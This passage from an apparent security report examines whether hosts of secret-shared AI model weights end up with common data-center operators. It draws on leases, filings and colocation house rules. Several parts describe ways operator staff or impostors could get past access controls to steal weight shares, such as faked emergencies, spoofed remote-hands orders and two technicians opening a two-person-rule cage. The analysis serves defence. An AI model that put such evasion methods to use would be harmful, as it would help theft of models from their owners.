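The experiment also shows that two machines next to each other can still be slow to respond. On the baseline setup, a round trip took about 800 microseconds, even though a single cable joined the servers. A signal could travel 80 kilometres through fibre and back in that time, so nearly all the delay came from the equipment and software. With the new cards and RDMA, a one-way message took about 1 microsecond.

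If the two servers were 10 kilometres apart, the fibre would add 100 microseconds to each round trip. The baseline setup's round trip would increase by about an eighth. The tuned setup's would rise from around 2 microseconds to around 100, which could erase much of the gain from tuning for a program that spends its time waiting on small messages.

Hosts in the same city are probably close enough for MPC software as most people run it today. Faster software would make distance matter more, because the delay from each kilometre would be a larger share of the total time. An owner who wanted the best possible speed would have a reason to put the hosts on the same street, and perhaps in the same building.

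### Three ways to be neighbours

Liu and colleagues propose three arrangements that would keep the parties close while leaving them under separate control.

In the most secure of these arrangements, large cloud companies build small data centres in the same city block and run fibre between them. A 150-metre cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs about $500, far less than the servers, and 200 metres of fibre adds only about a microsecond of delay. Each company employs its own technicians and guards, so no company's staff have physical access to more than one party's servers. The buildings would usually be under the same government, so for parties from countries that don't trust each other, the proposed remedy is a site that straddles a border.

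Few organisations can afford to build a data centre for this. In the next arrangement, those same cloud companies rent out their neighbouring sites as a service. A customer splits its data and uploads one share to each cloud, and the clouds do the computing. The upload crosses a slow long-distance network only once, and its size depends on the data, not on how long the computation runs. This would suit the owner of a model quite well, since the weights change rarely and the hosts use them constantly. However, Liu and colleagues knew of no cloud companies offering it.

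That leaves colocation, which is available now. Each party puts its own servers in the same facility and orders cross-connects between them. Ordinary cloud accounts can't easily replace this because, as far as Liu and colleagues know, cloud companies don't let different customers place machines with RDMA-style networking side by side.

The drawback is that the operator has physical access to every party's servers, though they think tamper-responding cages could plausibly overcome this. The operator's staff could add hardware to read memory, or run side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces of a computation such as its timing. Of the three arrangements, this is the only one an owner could use today, and the only one in which a single company's staff can reach all the hosts.

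They don't discuss the middle course of having each host rent from a different colocation operator in the same city. The Stockholm results suggest that this would slow current software only slightly in a city with enough operators. The hosts would lose some of the gains from tuned software, though, so they would remain tempted to move into the same facility later.

### World: billions of comparisons

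Companies already run MPC at scale for jobs other than language models. World ID, a project of the Worldcoin Foundation, issues proof that a person is human and hasn't signed up before. A device photographs both eyes and turns each iris into a code of 12,800 bits. The system then has to check the new codes against everyone else's without revealing any of the codes to any one server.

*Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes how three parties do this. They store the codes with a form of Shamir's secret sharing in which any two parties can recover them, so the privacy threshold *t* is 1. For each check, the parties first compute how similar two codes are, which needs almost no communication, and then compare the result with a cut-off, which needs many rounds of communication.

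In the main test, each party had eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, which sent data to the network without passing it through the main processor. The three parties compared 1,984 codes, from a batch of 32 people, with a database of about 4.2 million. This took 1.94 seconds, a rate of 4.29 billion comparisons per second. The cut-off stage took 1.57 seconds of that, even on links with a theoretical capacity of 3.2 terabits per second.

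All three parties' machines in that test were Amazon cloud servers, in a region the paper doesn't name. Using a single cloud company is reasonable for a speed test. But Bloemen and colleagues also expected the live nodes to have several fast links "in the same data-center", and they designed the protocol on that basis. Where they had a choice, they sent less data but used more rounds, because they assumed rounds would be quick.

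That choice would make the system much slower if the parties were later moved apart. In the version they chose, just the comparison with the cut-off takes 31 rounds. With a round trip of 70 milliseconds, the parties would spend at least 2.2 seconds per batch waiting, which is longer than the whole measured run. They could use some of that time to work on other batches.

The volume of data would be harder to hide. Bloemen and colleagues calculate that checking ten people per second against ten million entries would take about 130 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. At 2 cents per gigabyte, that would cost roughly $225,000 a day.

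The security argument depends on three parties not colluding. The paper doesn't require them to use different clouds, regions or building operators, and it doesn't say who would run the live nodes or where. If all three were in one data centre, the building operator's staff would have access to all of them, and a thief needs only two.

### Signal and Divvi Up: separate clouds

Signal's key-recovery system splits the secrets that let users recover their data after losing a phone. Divvi Up computes statistics from data that users' devices have split between servers. Liu and colleagues cite accounts of both systems when they report that people who run MPC in public clouds commonly think the parties must be in different clouds, so that no cloud company becomes a central point of attack. Some other projects settle for different regions of the same cloud.

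The Divvi Up account describes a system that analysed data from Covid exposure-notification apps. Yan and colleagues cite Apple and Google's white paper on that system as an example of using different clouds to prevent collusion.

Requiring separate clouds is a stronger rule than any in the World paper. It prevents an administrator at one cloud company from reading every party's memory, but it doesn't restrict who owns the buildings. Since cloud companies also rent from colocation operators, two parties can satisfy the rule and still have the same landlord. Using separate regions keeps any one technician away from most of the parties, but a large operator may have buildings in both regions.

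| System | Rule on separation | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| World ID | Three non-colluding parties | Cloud, region and building operator |
| Signal's key recovery | Different clouds | Building operator |
| Divvi Up | Different clouds | Building operator |

Signal and Divvi Up can keep their servers apart because their tasks need little communication. A recovery secret is short, and totalling statistics is mostly addition, which secret-sharing protocols do without any messages. World's task needs much more. At 21 bytes per comparison, each party sends about 13 gigabytes to check one person against ten million entries, so World's designers planned around a single data centre. The 16-token reply from Llama2-7B, a small model, took 659 gigabytes.

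## Leases and filings: which AI companies rent from the same operators

How easily two clouds could end up with the same landlord depends on how much of their space they rent. At the end of 2025, hyperscalers accounted for 48 percent of the world's data-center capacity, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*. They owned almost 60 percent of that and leased the rest. CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off* gives a fuller breakdown of Synergy's count:

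| Part of world capacity | 2018 | 2025 | 2031 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers, owned | 12% | 26% | 40% |
| Hyperscalers, leased | 10% | 22% | 27% |
| Other colocation | 22% | 20% | 14% |
| Companies' own sites | 56% | 32% | 19% |

By these numbers, hyperscalers own 54 percent of their capacity rather than almost 60, so the part they lease is probably between 19 and 22 percent of the world total. With other colocation included, about 40 percent of all capacity is rented.

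Hyperscalers are now building capacity faster than they are renting it, but they are renting more too. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) forecasts that the capacity they own in the United States will double within two years. Synergy also expects total hyperscale capacity to more than triple by 2031. Based on the percentages in the table, leased capacity would then be at least 2.6 times its 2025 level.

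Shah and Feldman put colocation at roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. That matches the "other colocation" row, so their figure seems to leave out the space hyperscalers lease, which would roughly double it. They also say, without giving a source, that colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers. That can't be a share of capacity on Synergy's count, because rented space is only about 60 percent of everything outside companies' own sites. It could be right as a count of buildings if colocation sites are smaller and more numerous than the ones cloud companies own.

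Neoclouds depend on landlords even more. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists 43 data centers with more than 850 megawatts of active power, up from 10 data centers and about 70 megawatts two years earlier. (The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can supply.) CoreWeave leases or licenses space in these data centers from other companies and acknowledges that it doesn't control how those companies operate them. At the time of the report, it had only begun to develop its own data centers, starting with a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey. By mid-2026 it had 1.5 gigawatts of active power and about 3.7 gigawatts under contract, according to its *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand*.

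CoreWeave shares some of these buildings with other tenants. It says in its annual report that its control over equipment such as generators depends partly on how many tenants a building has. It also lists misconduct by employees and contractors among the risks to its sites, and warns that its reviews of its landlords' security can't ensure that security is good enough.

### CoreWeave's building and its guests

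In August 2025 Applied Digital, a Dallas data-center company, leased six 25-megawatt halls in one building to CoreWeave. Their combined 150 megawatts equaled about a sixth of CoreWeave's total active power at the end of the year. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) includes the contract, with some details redacted.

The contract defines the campus as the data-center buildings within the project that the landlord or its affiliates own, regardless of who rents them. If Applied Digital leased a neighboring building to a rival of CoreWeave, both tenants would be on the same campus, and some of the same staff could probably reach both. The names of the other buildings are redacted in the published copy.

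The landlord on the lease is APLD ELN-02 C LLC, which rents the land from another Applied Digital company. Sorting hosts by the landlord named on each lease could therefore lead someone to mistake two subsidiaries of one operator for two operators. The landlord could also change during the lease. CoreWeave evidently considered this, because the contract's definition of an acceptable new owner excludes CoreWeave's competitors.

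Under Section 10.5 of its lease, CoreWeave may bring in its own colocation customers without the landlord's consent. The lease's definitions allow these customers to install and run their own equipment in CoreWeave's halls and connect it to other customers' equipment there. They must follow the lease and the building rules, and they get a licence to use the space rather than a lease. CoreWeave generally needs consent to sublet.

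Such a guest might be another host of the same split model. If the model's owner asked the guest who its landlord was, the guest would truthfully name CoreWeave, and CoreWeave would in turn name Applied Digital. The owner would have to trace the leases up to the company that runs the building to discover that both hosts were in the same place. CoreWeave would also belong on the list of operators, since its own staff work in the hall where the guest keeps its servers.

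### Whose equipment is inside?

A lease in Fluidstack's name doesn't identify the companies whose models run in the leased space. Fluidstack is a neocloud, and *Financing the Data Center Boom* (Kohli, Solomakhina et al., 2026) lists startups, research labs and enterprises as customers of neoclouds.

Fluidstack also has several landlords. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025) covers a 15-year lease for 245 megawatts. Hut 8 must also offer Fluidstack up to 1,000 more megawatts at the same campus before offering them to anyone else. Cooley, the law firm that advised Fluidstack, also lists a $3 billion lease with Cipher Mining and several deals with TeraWulf, all signed in the second half of 2025. To tell which operator can get to a share that Fluidstack holds, the owner needs to know which site it is at.

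Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) describes Fluidstack's leases at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in New York State, worth about $6.7 billion over ten years. Google guarantees $3.2 billion of what Fluidstack owes. Kohli and colleagues explain that investors consider neoclouds risky tenants and want a stronger company behind them. Google's guarantee is only a promise to pay, and doesn't put Google's staff or servers in the building.

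Google has more than a financial role at TeraWulf's other campus, in Abernathy, Texas. According to TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement*, dated September 2025, a subsidiary of Aligned Data Centers owns the land and leases it to FS AB LLC, which subleases data-center space to Fluidstack. Fluidstack probably owns part of FS AB LLC, since TeraWulf (2026) describes the campus as a joint venture with Fluidstack in which TeraWulf has the majority.

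The agreement covers equipment that Google might own inside Fluidstack's space. Google can claim compensation if someone damages it and gets time to remove it if the lease ends. Fluidstack has also signed a site access agreement with other "Colocation Parties", whom the document doesn't name, and Google might buy their equipment. Somebody other than Fluidstack apparently planned to keep equipment at Abernathy, but none of this proves that Google has machines there.

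Google may also become the tenant. If Fluidstack fails to pay its rent or becomes insolvent, the landlord and Google have 90 days to agree on a replacement. If they can't, Google can pay a fee and let the lease end, or take over the lease. During the first six years, it must take over the lease if the installed equipment can use at least half of the agreed power. After paying the fee, Google can choose to receive a stake in the landlord.

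Two hosts that hold shares of a split model may not stay separate. If the owner gives one share to Fluidstack and another to Google, both shares might be in the same hall from the start, or Google might take over Fluidstack's space after a default.

### Documented overlaps

Lake Mariner is the clearest case of two AI hosts renting from one operator. TeraWulf has leased 60 megawatts there to Core42, an AI cloud company from Abu Dhabi, and 380 megawatts to Fluidstack. MarketBeat's account of a TeraWulf earnings call suggests that the two tenants occupy different buildings. Core42's capacity was due to be fully running by the end of March 2026, while TeraWulf planned to deliver the first of the Fluidstack buildings in mid-May.

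Two tenants that both run frontier models in one operator's building would be more telling, but no such case seems to be documented today. The nearest is in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe is building a campus for Oracle and OpenAI. Sacra's *Abilene Project Drives $250M 2026 Revenue* describes Crusoe as leasing the capacity to Oracle's cloud business for OpenAI's use, so Oracle holds the lease but the models are OpenAI's.

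CoStar reports that Crusoe also plans two buildings for Microsoft on an adjacent campus. Microsoft will run its own AI models and services there, according to Briefly's *Microsoft lays claim to Crusoe's new 900 MW DC campus*. w.media's *Microsoft to add 900 MW to AI campus in Abilene, Texas* (2026) puts the planned total for the whole site at 2.1 gigawatts. Day's *Microsoft will lease Crusoe's 900 MW data center in Abilene, Texas* gives mid-2027 as the expected date for Microsoft's first building, so the two tenants are not expected to operate side by side before then. It is unclear whether Crusoe's technicians will look after both campuses once they are finished.

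Day adds that Oracle and OpenAI had reportedly planned to use this project before they withdrew. A site with enough electricity is valuable to any AI company, so when one gives it up, a rival may well rent it next. Kohli and colleagues call power, not money, the main constraint on building data centers, and note that new grid connections often take years.

| What the hosts share | Operator and site | Hosts | Evidence |
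|---|---|---|---|
| A hall | Applied Digital, CoreWeave's building | CoreWeave and any customers it admits | The lease permits this, but no customer is known |
| A hall or building | TeraWulf's joint venture, Abernathy | Fluidstack and unnamed parties, perhaps Google | The agreement provides for outside equipment, but none is confirmed |
| A campus | TeraWulf, Lake Mariner | Core42 and Fluidstack | Documented, apparently in separate buildings |
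| Adjacent campuses | Crusoe, Abilene | Oracle and Microsoft | Documented, but Microsoft's first building isn't due until 2027 |
| Only a landlord | TeraWulf, Lake Mariner and Abernathy | Core42 in New York, Fluidstack in Texas | Documented, though Fluidstack part-owns the Texas venture |

If two hosts share a hall, one technician could reach both in a single shift, and a repair at one host's racks is a good excuse for being near the other's. Separate buildings on a campus may require separate badges, but the same security office can probably issue both. If the hosts share only a landlord, a thief would need an accomplice at each site or one who travels between them.

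Suppose Core42 and Fluidstack each held a share at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, and CoreWeave held the third in Applied Digital's building. If any two shares are enough to recover the weights (*t* = 1), TeraWulf's staff could get to enough shares to recover them. If Fluidstack moved its share to its Hut 8 site, each operator would house only one share. The owner of the weights could make that change without replacing any of the three companies, but it would need to know which site each one used.

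### American and Chinese tenants under one roof

Shah and Feldman worry about other tenants as well as staff. They argue that an American company could be training its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese company, which Chinese law can oblige to help the country's intelligence services. That tenant could plant a device nearby or tamper with hardware. They think the danger is greatest abroad, where American oversight is weaker. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are investing billions of dollars in data centers across Southeast Asia, and American companies are looking for space in the same markets, where there are hardly any vacancies.

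The shortage of space makes this plausible, but Shah and Feldman don't name a building where an American and a Chinese AI company are both tenants. "One rack away" also describes a retail hall, whereas the big AI leases on record cover whole halls or buildings. Even in a retail hall, a neighbour would have to break into the American company's cage or get help from someone with a key, such as one of the operator's technicians. For a split model, the main danger of a hostile neighbour is probably that it has a reason to bribe the staff and plenty of chances to meet them.

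Kohli and colleagues' claim that landlords rarely advertise their other tenants seems right for most tenants but not for the largest ones. Landlords listed on American stock exchanges have to report their most important contracts, which is why Applied Digital published its lease with CoreWeave. TeraWulf names both Core42 and Fluidstack in its results. But the CoreWeave lease hides the neighbouring buildings, and the Abernathy agreement doesn't name the other parties with equipment. Kohli and colleagues also say data-center contracts have often included onerous confidentiality terms, though they think these are easing.

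As a result, the public record covers mainly huge leases, in which a tenant has at least a hall of its own. A smaller AI company with a few cages in a retail hall will rarely appear in a landlord's filings, even though the operator's technicians work most closely with tenants' machines in these halls. The lack of a documented case of two hosts in one hall is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

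Shah and Feldman recommend that companies with frontier AI systems at least find out who their neighbours are. That is sensible, but this information can go out of date, especially if a neighbouring tenant can admit customers without the landlord's consent. They also suggest that regulators set standards for building access and staff screening, which would affect the operator more directly.

A US rule from January 2025 would have restricted where companies could store model weights and required them to keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman consider the rule effectively dead. The separate-server requirement wouldn't have prevented one operator from housing several hosts of a split model, because those hosts already use separate servers.

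### Whole buildings

The size of AI leases is the best evidence that rival companies don't crowd into the same hall. Kohli and colleagues report that many data-center projects secure financing based on a single main tenant. CoreWeave seems to be the only tenant in its Applied Digital building, since the contract places shared areas outside it. Crusoe describes Microsoft's campus in Abilene as dedicated.

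Theft is harder in a data centre with only one tenant, because fewer strangers have a reason to enter and a person who doesn't belong is easier to notice.

Even when one tenant leases a whole building, the landlord still has a role there. Applied Digital, for example, remains responsible for the entry system, power and liquid cooling in CoreWeave's building. Hyperscalers often sign leases under which they pay for maintenance, as Kohli and colleagues note, but the landlord's staff may still do the work. If the operator leases a second whole building to another host, it can reach both hosts, just as it could if they rented cages in the same hall.

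A host can remove the landlord from the list only by owning and running its building. According to CRN, hyperscalers owned about a quarter of the world's capacity in 2025, so this is a realistic option for a share held by one of them. The owner would still have to ask who guards and maintains the building, because a contractor that does this work for several hosts could have access to all of them.

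## Contracts and house rules: what operator staff may touch and whom they must escort

Technicians with access to several hosts' servers work under rules about when they may open a cage and what they may touch inside it. Operators set these rules in their contracts and in house rules that tenants agree to follow. These documents show what access an operator permits, but not how its staff behave. A technician could obey every rule and still spend time alone with the running servers of all three hosts in the same week. A technician who breaks the rules has to get past whatever enforces them, such as a lock, a camera or a colleague.

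### What a technician may do at the rack

Cologix runs retail sites across the United States and Canada. Its tenant guide, *Policies and Procedures* (2023), lists the jobs its technicians do on request, most of which resemble those in Equinix's catalogue. The technicians also type commands at a console, and mount and cable new equipment. At some sites, they plug a Cologix computer into the management port of a tenant's switch and let the tenant control the computer through a screen-sharing call.

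Cologix also forbids its technicians from connecting a Cologix device to a tenant's network or plugging a USB stick into a Cologix device, even to download a tenant's logs. These rules could stop an honest technician from copying files for someone posing as the tenant, but a dishonest technician could bring a device from home.

A server can require a password before anyone types commands at its console, but physical work is harder to restrict. A technician who mounts a new server could tamper with it before it goes into service.

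An older contract, Equinix's *Master Services Agreement* (2008) with LinkedIn, states the limits on staff more directly. It includes Equinix's house rules from 2005. Equinix promised not to touch, repair or operate a tenant's equipment except in an emergency, where other parts of the contract allowed the work, or where the tenant had authorised it "explicitly or implicitly" by using remote hands. Implicit authorisation could cover a lot. For example, a tenant who asks for a new cable in a crowded rack presumably also accepts that the technician will move the other cables.

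The contract also let Equinix use contractors for any of its duties, so the person in the cage might not have been an Equinix employee. Equinix still uses outside companies to help manage its sites. Its security personnel go through background and criminal checks.

### Orders from an impostor

A thief who can place orders in a host's name could mail a small device to the data center and order a technician to plug it in. The technician would think the host had asked for it, so the thief may not need to bribe anyone.

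Cologix tries to prevent this by refusing remote-hands orders sent by email. When someone phones in an order, the support staff call back on a number from the tenant's records. They ask whether to use the office, mobile or home number, but they don't read the number out. Tenants can also order through a website, where the call-back rule doesn't apply, so a thief with a stolen login could probably avoid it.

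Equinix's 2008 contract made its tenant LinkedIn responsible for everything anyone did under LinkedIn's account. Equinix had no duty to check that a person using the password had LinkedIn's permission.

Splitting the weights helps against this kind of theft even when the hosts share an operator. Each host has its own account, so the thief has to break into more than *t* accounts. A shared operator might even help, because a technician who gets the same odd request from three tenants may become suspicious.

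### Visits that no tenant requested

Operator staff also enter cages on their own initiative. Cologix doesn't allow cardboard, paper or flammable material in cages, and its staff may remove these, as well as disconnected or unused equipment, without telling the tenant first. A dead server waiting for a spare part could easily look unused, and its drives might still hold the host's share, protected only by encryption.

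Under the 2008 contract, Equinix could enter a tenant's space during an emergency, when carrying out the tenant's orders, or when doing work that other tenants needed. The contract didn't require the tenant to be present in any of these cases.

Equinix's more recent rule that staff don't ask permission for service work and routine maintenance may not apply everywhere. Equinix lists it among changes at its three data centers in Manila, which it has been integrating into its business. Equinix also scheduled an audit of all assets at those sites from June to December 2025, which involved opening cabinets. If three hosts had rented cabinets in one of those buildings, this ordinary stocktake could have given the same person a legitimate reason to open all three hosts' cabinets without a repair ticket.

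Operator staff also approach racks on patrol. At the Manila sites, Equinix staff who find a rack open will close it and notify the tenant through its account manager. Anyone taking equipment out of the building needs a shipment ticket, which a guard checks. That makes it harder to steal a server, but it wouldn't stop someone from copying a share onto a pocket-sized device.

Tenants can limit these visits by registering a space restriction, after which Equinix no longer assumes that it has permission to enter. Equinix says restrictions don't apply to a tenant's own employees, or to vendors and visitors who have permanent access or a valid visit ticket. In practice, they mainly bind Equinix's staff, which few of the other rules do. However, Equinix runs the system that stores the restrictions, and its support team enters any non-standard ones. A restriction may therefore stop a technician who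 has no reason to enter the cage, but it offers less protection against the staff who administer it.

### Keys and cameras

Operators usually keep a way to open a tenant's lock, even if the tenant buys a better one. Tenants who bring their own cabinets to Cologix must give its operations staff a copy of the keys and get their written approval to use their own locks or cameras.

Under Equinix's *Physical Security for Installs and Deployments*, tenants of private cages have more choice. They can, for example, add their own card reader to Equinix's system. The tenant's reader can't open the door on its own or override Equinix's, and the tenant must give Equinix two cards to use. This adds a second record of who came in, which is useful if the tenant keeps it where Equinix's staff can't alter it.

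In the stronger arrangement, Equinix removes its own devices and the tenant alone controls the door. The tenant has to accept responsibility for any harm caused by delayed entry. Equinix keeps the right to enter in an emergency, so it must have some way through the door, perhaps a spare key or a cutting tool. Even so, a technician could no longer enter with just an Equinix badge and a plausible reason.

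Small tenants can't get this. In a shared cage, a tenant can have an electronic cabinet lock only if Equinix manages it, and the cheapest cabinets come with a combination lock that the tenant can't replace.

Equinix normally has a camera inside each private cage, pointing at the door. Tenants can pay for more cameras to cover particular rows or cabinets, including one mounted at the top of a cabinet and pointed down at whoever opens it. Equinix supplies these cameras and keeps the recordings. If one of its technicians stole a share, Equinix would hold the main evidence against its own employee.

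A tenant can ask to install its own cameras, provided they show only that tenant's space and record no sound. It could send the footage to its offices, where the operator's staff couldn't delete it. The footage would show who opened a rack and for how long, but probably not whether a part they fitted had been tampered with.

### One room for the cables

Someone who wants to tap the traffic between hosts may not need to enter a cage. Cologix sends every connection through its meet-me room and manages all cabling outside tenants' cages and cabinets. Tenants can't run their own meet-me rooms or connect to each other over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. Two hosts in the same building therefore have to use a cable that Cologix staff can reach, and rely on encryption to protect their traffic.

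The lease between Applied Digital and CoreWeave has a narrower rule. CoreWeave must order cross-connects to telecom carriers through the landlord, and these connections must be in one of the building's two meet-me rooms. But CoreWeave's customers may connect their equipment to each other inside its halls, so two hosts there could probably run a cable between their racks without using the meet-me rooms. CoreWeave's staff could still reach that cable.

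### Who needs an escort?

In practice, most escort rules apply to the tenant's visitors and not to the operator's staff, so they offer less protection against a technician acting alone than they seem to.

At Cologix, a visitor must show government-issued identification and stay with a badge holder at all times. A tenant's employee who has a badge can come and go at any hour without notice. The escort rule keeps strangers from wandering between the cages, but it offers little protection from the operator's own technicians.

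STACK is a wholesale operator, and its *Lease Policies and Procedures* has more detailed escort rules. The tenant keeps a list of people who may enter. Anyone else the tenant invites must stay with a person on the list, who can escort no more than five guests at once. Guests get cards that don't open any doors. STACK's own representatives show their badges to security and use the card reader, and the policies don't require the tenant to escort them.

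The operator sometimes provides the escort. Tenants can order an Equinix guard to accompany a visitor to their cage. Equinix staff will also walk a tenant to its space and unlock the cage or cabinet at no charge. This is convenient for a tenant without a local office, but the escorts work for the company whose access worries the owner of the weights.

Equinix's 2008 contract went further by allowing its staff to accompany a tenant throughout a visit. Staff had to stay far enough away not to see anything confidential, but the contract addressed this risk only for visits by the tenant, when someone from the tenant was already there to notice.

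The same contract covered visits by the building's owner, since Equinix doesn't own every building it operates in. If the owner wanted to see a tenant's space, Equinix had to accompany the owner, give the tenant advance notice where practicable and let the tenant attend. Equinix's own technicians needed no such escort, though the rule would be useful if it applied to Equinix too.

Neither Cologix's guide nor STACK's policies require a tenant to escort operator staff. STACK's policies are attached to its leases, though, and a lease could add its own conditions. A tenant could also choose to send someone to watch each job, but for a host with servers in many cities, this would defeat much of the purpose of remote hands.

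### The missing page in CoreWeave's lease

A lease written for AI servers is the best place to look for a stricter rule. In CoreWeave's building, Applied Digital runs the entry system, power and liquid cooling, provides the guards and video surveillance, and maintains the fire suppression. It has no duty to repair the servers, so its staff may not need to open them, but some of the equipment it runs or maintains is probably close to the racks.

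Section 17.16 of the lease, "Access by Landlord", makes the landlord's access subject to Schedule N. The rest of the section is redacted in the published copy, and the schedules are missing. Elsewhere in the lease, the landlord promises to comply with Schedule N, which also applies to the building's access-control system and to several rights the landlord reserves, such as filming people at the entrances.

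So Schedule N probably contains security requirements that CoreWeave negotiated, and one could be that CoreWeave's staff escort the landlord's staff. As a tenant renting 150 megawatts, CoreWeave had the bargaining power to ask for that. The public text doesn't show whether the lease includes this requirement, and we can't infer from one lease what other AI companies have agreed to.

Under the lease, CoreWeave can ask the landlord to reschedule maintenance on the building's equipment with at least 30 days' notice, and the landlord must agree if it reasonably can. This would help CoreWeave have someone present during the work, whether or not Schedule N requires it.

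### Emergencies and unpaid bills

Equinix reserves the right to enter a cage in an emergency, even when the tenant controls the only lock. This is reasonable, because a fire in one cage threatens the whole hall. But a technician who can cause or fake an emergency may be able to get past the strongest lock Equinix offers.

An emergency can also last for months. TechRadar's *Equinix restricts customer access to its data centers as cornavirus crisis hits* describes how Equinix limited tenants' visits early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Its technicians installed equipment that tenants would otherwise have installed themselves, and its staff moved new deliveries to the racks. Any host that relied on sending an employee to watch operator staff would have struggled to do so while those staff were doing more of the work.

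STACK's policies allow entry for smaller problems. Tenants must keep the hot and cold air in a hall separate, partly by fitting panels over gaps in the racks. If STACK decides that a fault in this system is a hazard, it can either give the tenant 24 hours to fix the fault or fix it itself at the tenant's expense.

A tenant that stops paying can lose access to its servers. Under the 2008 contract, Equinix could cut the power and lock the tenant out if the tenant didn't pay within ten business days of a warning. The deadline was one hour for a breach that seriously interfered with the site or other tenants. If the contract ended and the tenant left equipment behind, Equinix could put it in storage immediately or sell it after 30 days' notice.

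The main concern with a split model is that drives holding a share could leave the building. The owner can reduce this risk by refreshing the shares as soon as a host gets into financial trouble.

CoreWeave has better terms with its landlord, Applied Digital, which gave up the right to hold CoreWeave's equipment as security for unpaid rent unless it wins a court judgment. If CoreWeave leaves equipment behind when the lease ends, Applied Digital may remove it after a grace period, but can treat it as abandoned only if CoreWeave doesn't collect it within 30 days of a written notice.

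### Who pays when someone breaks the rules

Penalties in house rules apply mainly to tenants. If a tenant's people ignore STACK's policies, STACK can remove them, restrict the tenant's access or charge the tenant more. The policies set no penalty for STACK's own staff, though STACK could still choose to discipline or dismiss an employee.

Under the 2008 contract, Equinix accepted responsibility for employees and contractors who carried out its duties, but limited its liability for a remote-hands job to the fee for that job. If a technician made an error during a job that cost a few hundred dollars, Equinix could therefore have owed only that amount in damages, whatever the server held.

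Equinix's overall liability limit had an exception for leaks of confidential information. But the tenant had to label information as confidential when disclosing it to Equinix, and a host doesn't disclose its share to the operator at all, so the exception probably would not have covered a share stolen from a running server. The owner of the weights would have been in an even weaker position, because the contract gave no rights to outsiders, including the tenant's customers.

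The CoreWeave lease gives the tenant a stronger remedy. If the landlord breaks its promises, including those in Schedule N, and doesn't fix the problem in time, CoreWeave can end the lease and claim damages. The lease caps the landlord's total liability, but the amount is redacted. The prospect of losing a tenant that fills a whole building gives the operator's managers a good reason to supervise their staff, but it would do little to deter an employee who expected never to be caught.

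### What large tenants add

Where Google keeps servers in other companies' data centers, it adds its own biometric scanners, cameras and metal detectors, which work independently of the operator's. It also controls the network connections.

The independence of Google's controls matters more than the number of devices. If the operator's staff have to pass Google's scanner, someone who controls the operator's badge system can't secretly let a technician in. If a technician gets in, Google has its own record. Google doesn't specify whether the operator's staff can enter its space alone, or what happens during a fire, so it's unclear how far these controls limit the staff's access.

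These measures protect only Google's share. Suppose Google holds one share and two smaller hosts hold the others in ordinary cages in the same building. With *t* = 1, a thief can steal the model using only the smaller hosts' shares. With *t* = 2, the thief also needs Google's share, so Google's scanners protect the whole model.

Leasing a whole hall also makes it easier for a tenant to photograph its racks without capturing other tenants' equipment. A tenant that does this after every visit has a better chance of noticing an unfamiliar cable or box. Cologix protects the privacy of other tenants by requiring approval from local staff before a tenant takes photographs or videos inside its sites. STACK lets its tenants take photographs in their own space.

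A host could also employ a guard to watch the racks, as Liu and colleagues suggest. At Cologix the guard would have to be unarmed, because only law enforcement officers may carry firearms there. That probably matters little, since the guard would be there to watch a technician rather than fight off a raid.

### Two people at the door

Equinix also sells a two-person rule, meant to stop a technician from acting alone. The cage opens only if two people with access present their credentials within a set time. As Equinix describes the rule, neither has to work for the tenant, so two of the operator's technicians could open the door together.

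A rough calculation shows that the rule is still worth having. Suppose an operator has 30 people with access to the hosts' cages, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being willing to steal. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent, while the chance that at least two are is about 3.6 percent.

If one operator houses all three hosts, these figures don't depend on how many shares the thief needs. The same person, or the same pair, can go from cage to cage. If each host uses a different operator with 30 such people, the thief needs willing staff at two or three companies:

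| Where the hosts are | One person can open a cage | Two people needed |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 26% | 3.6% |
| Three operators, thief needs two shares | 17% | 0.4% |
| Three operators, thief needs all three | 1.8% | 0.005% |

If a thief needs any two of the three shares, a single operator with the two-person rule is safer than three operators without it. If the thief needs all three, using separate operators helps more than the rule does. Using both separate operators and the rule is far better than using either alone.

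The 1 percent figure is invented, and the calculation overstates the risk by assuming that a thief can find every willing employee without alerting anyone. But two colleagues on the same shift may influence each other, and a single administrator may be able to change who has access. Either would make the two-person rule weaker than the table suggests.

The hosts could also ask the operator never to send the same technician to more than *t* of them. Neither Cologix's guide nor STACK's policies contain such a rule, and ordinary tenants have no reason to want one. To request it, the hosts would have to tell the operator that they belong together, and a dishonest employee would then also learn which cages to visit. They could instead compare their own entry records privately and look for repeated names.

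Most of the rules that do bind operator staff depend on the operator to enforce them:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Whom it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted and forbidden remote-hands jobs (Cologix) | Technicians | The operator | One employee |
| Call-back for phone orders (Cologix) | Callers and support staff | The operator | Mainly impostors |
| Escorts for visitors (Cologix, STACK) | Tenants' visitors | The operator's guards and the escorts | Neither an employee nor the operator |
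| Approval for a tenant's own locks and cameras (Cologix) | Tenants | The operator | Neither |
| All connections through the meet-me room (Cologix) | Tenants | The operator | Neither |
| Space restriction (Equinix) | Mainly operator staff | The operator | One employee |
| Two-person rule (Equinix) | Anyone entering the cage | The operator's door system | One employee |
| Door controlled only by the tenant (Equinix) | Everyone, except in an emergency | The tenant | Both an employee and the operator |
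| Separate scanners and cameras (Google) | Probably everyone entering Google's space | The tenant | Probably both |
| Schedule N (Applied Digital) | The landlord | CoreWeave, by ending the lease or suing | The operator, on unpublished terms |
| No claim on equipment for unpaid rent (Applied Digital) | The landlord | The courts | The operator |

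## Audits and security standards: what they test and what they leave out

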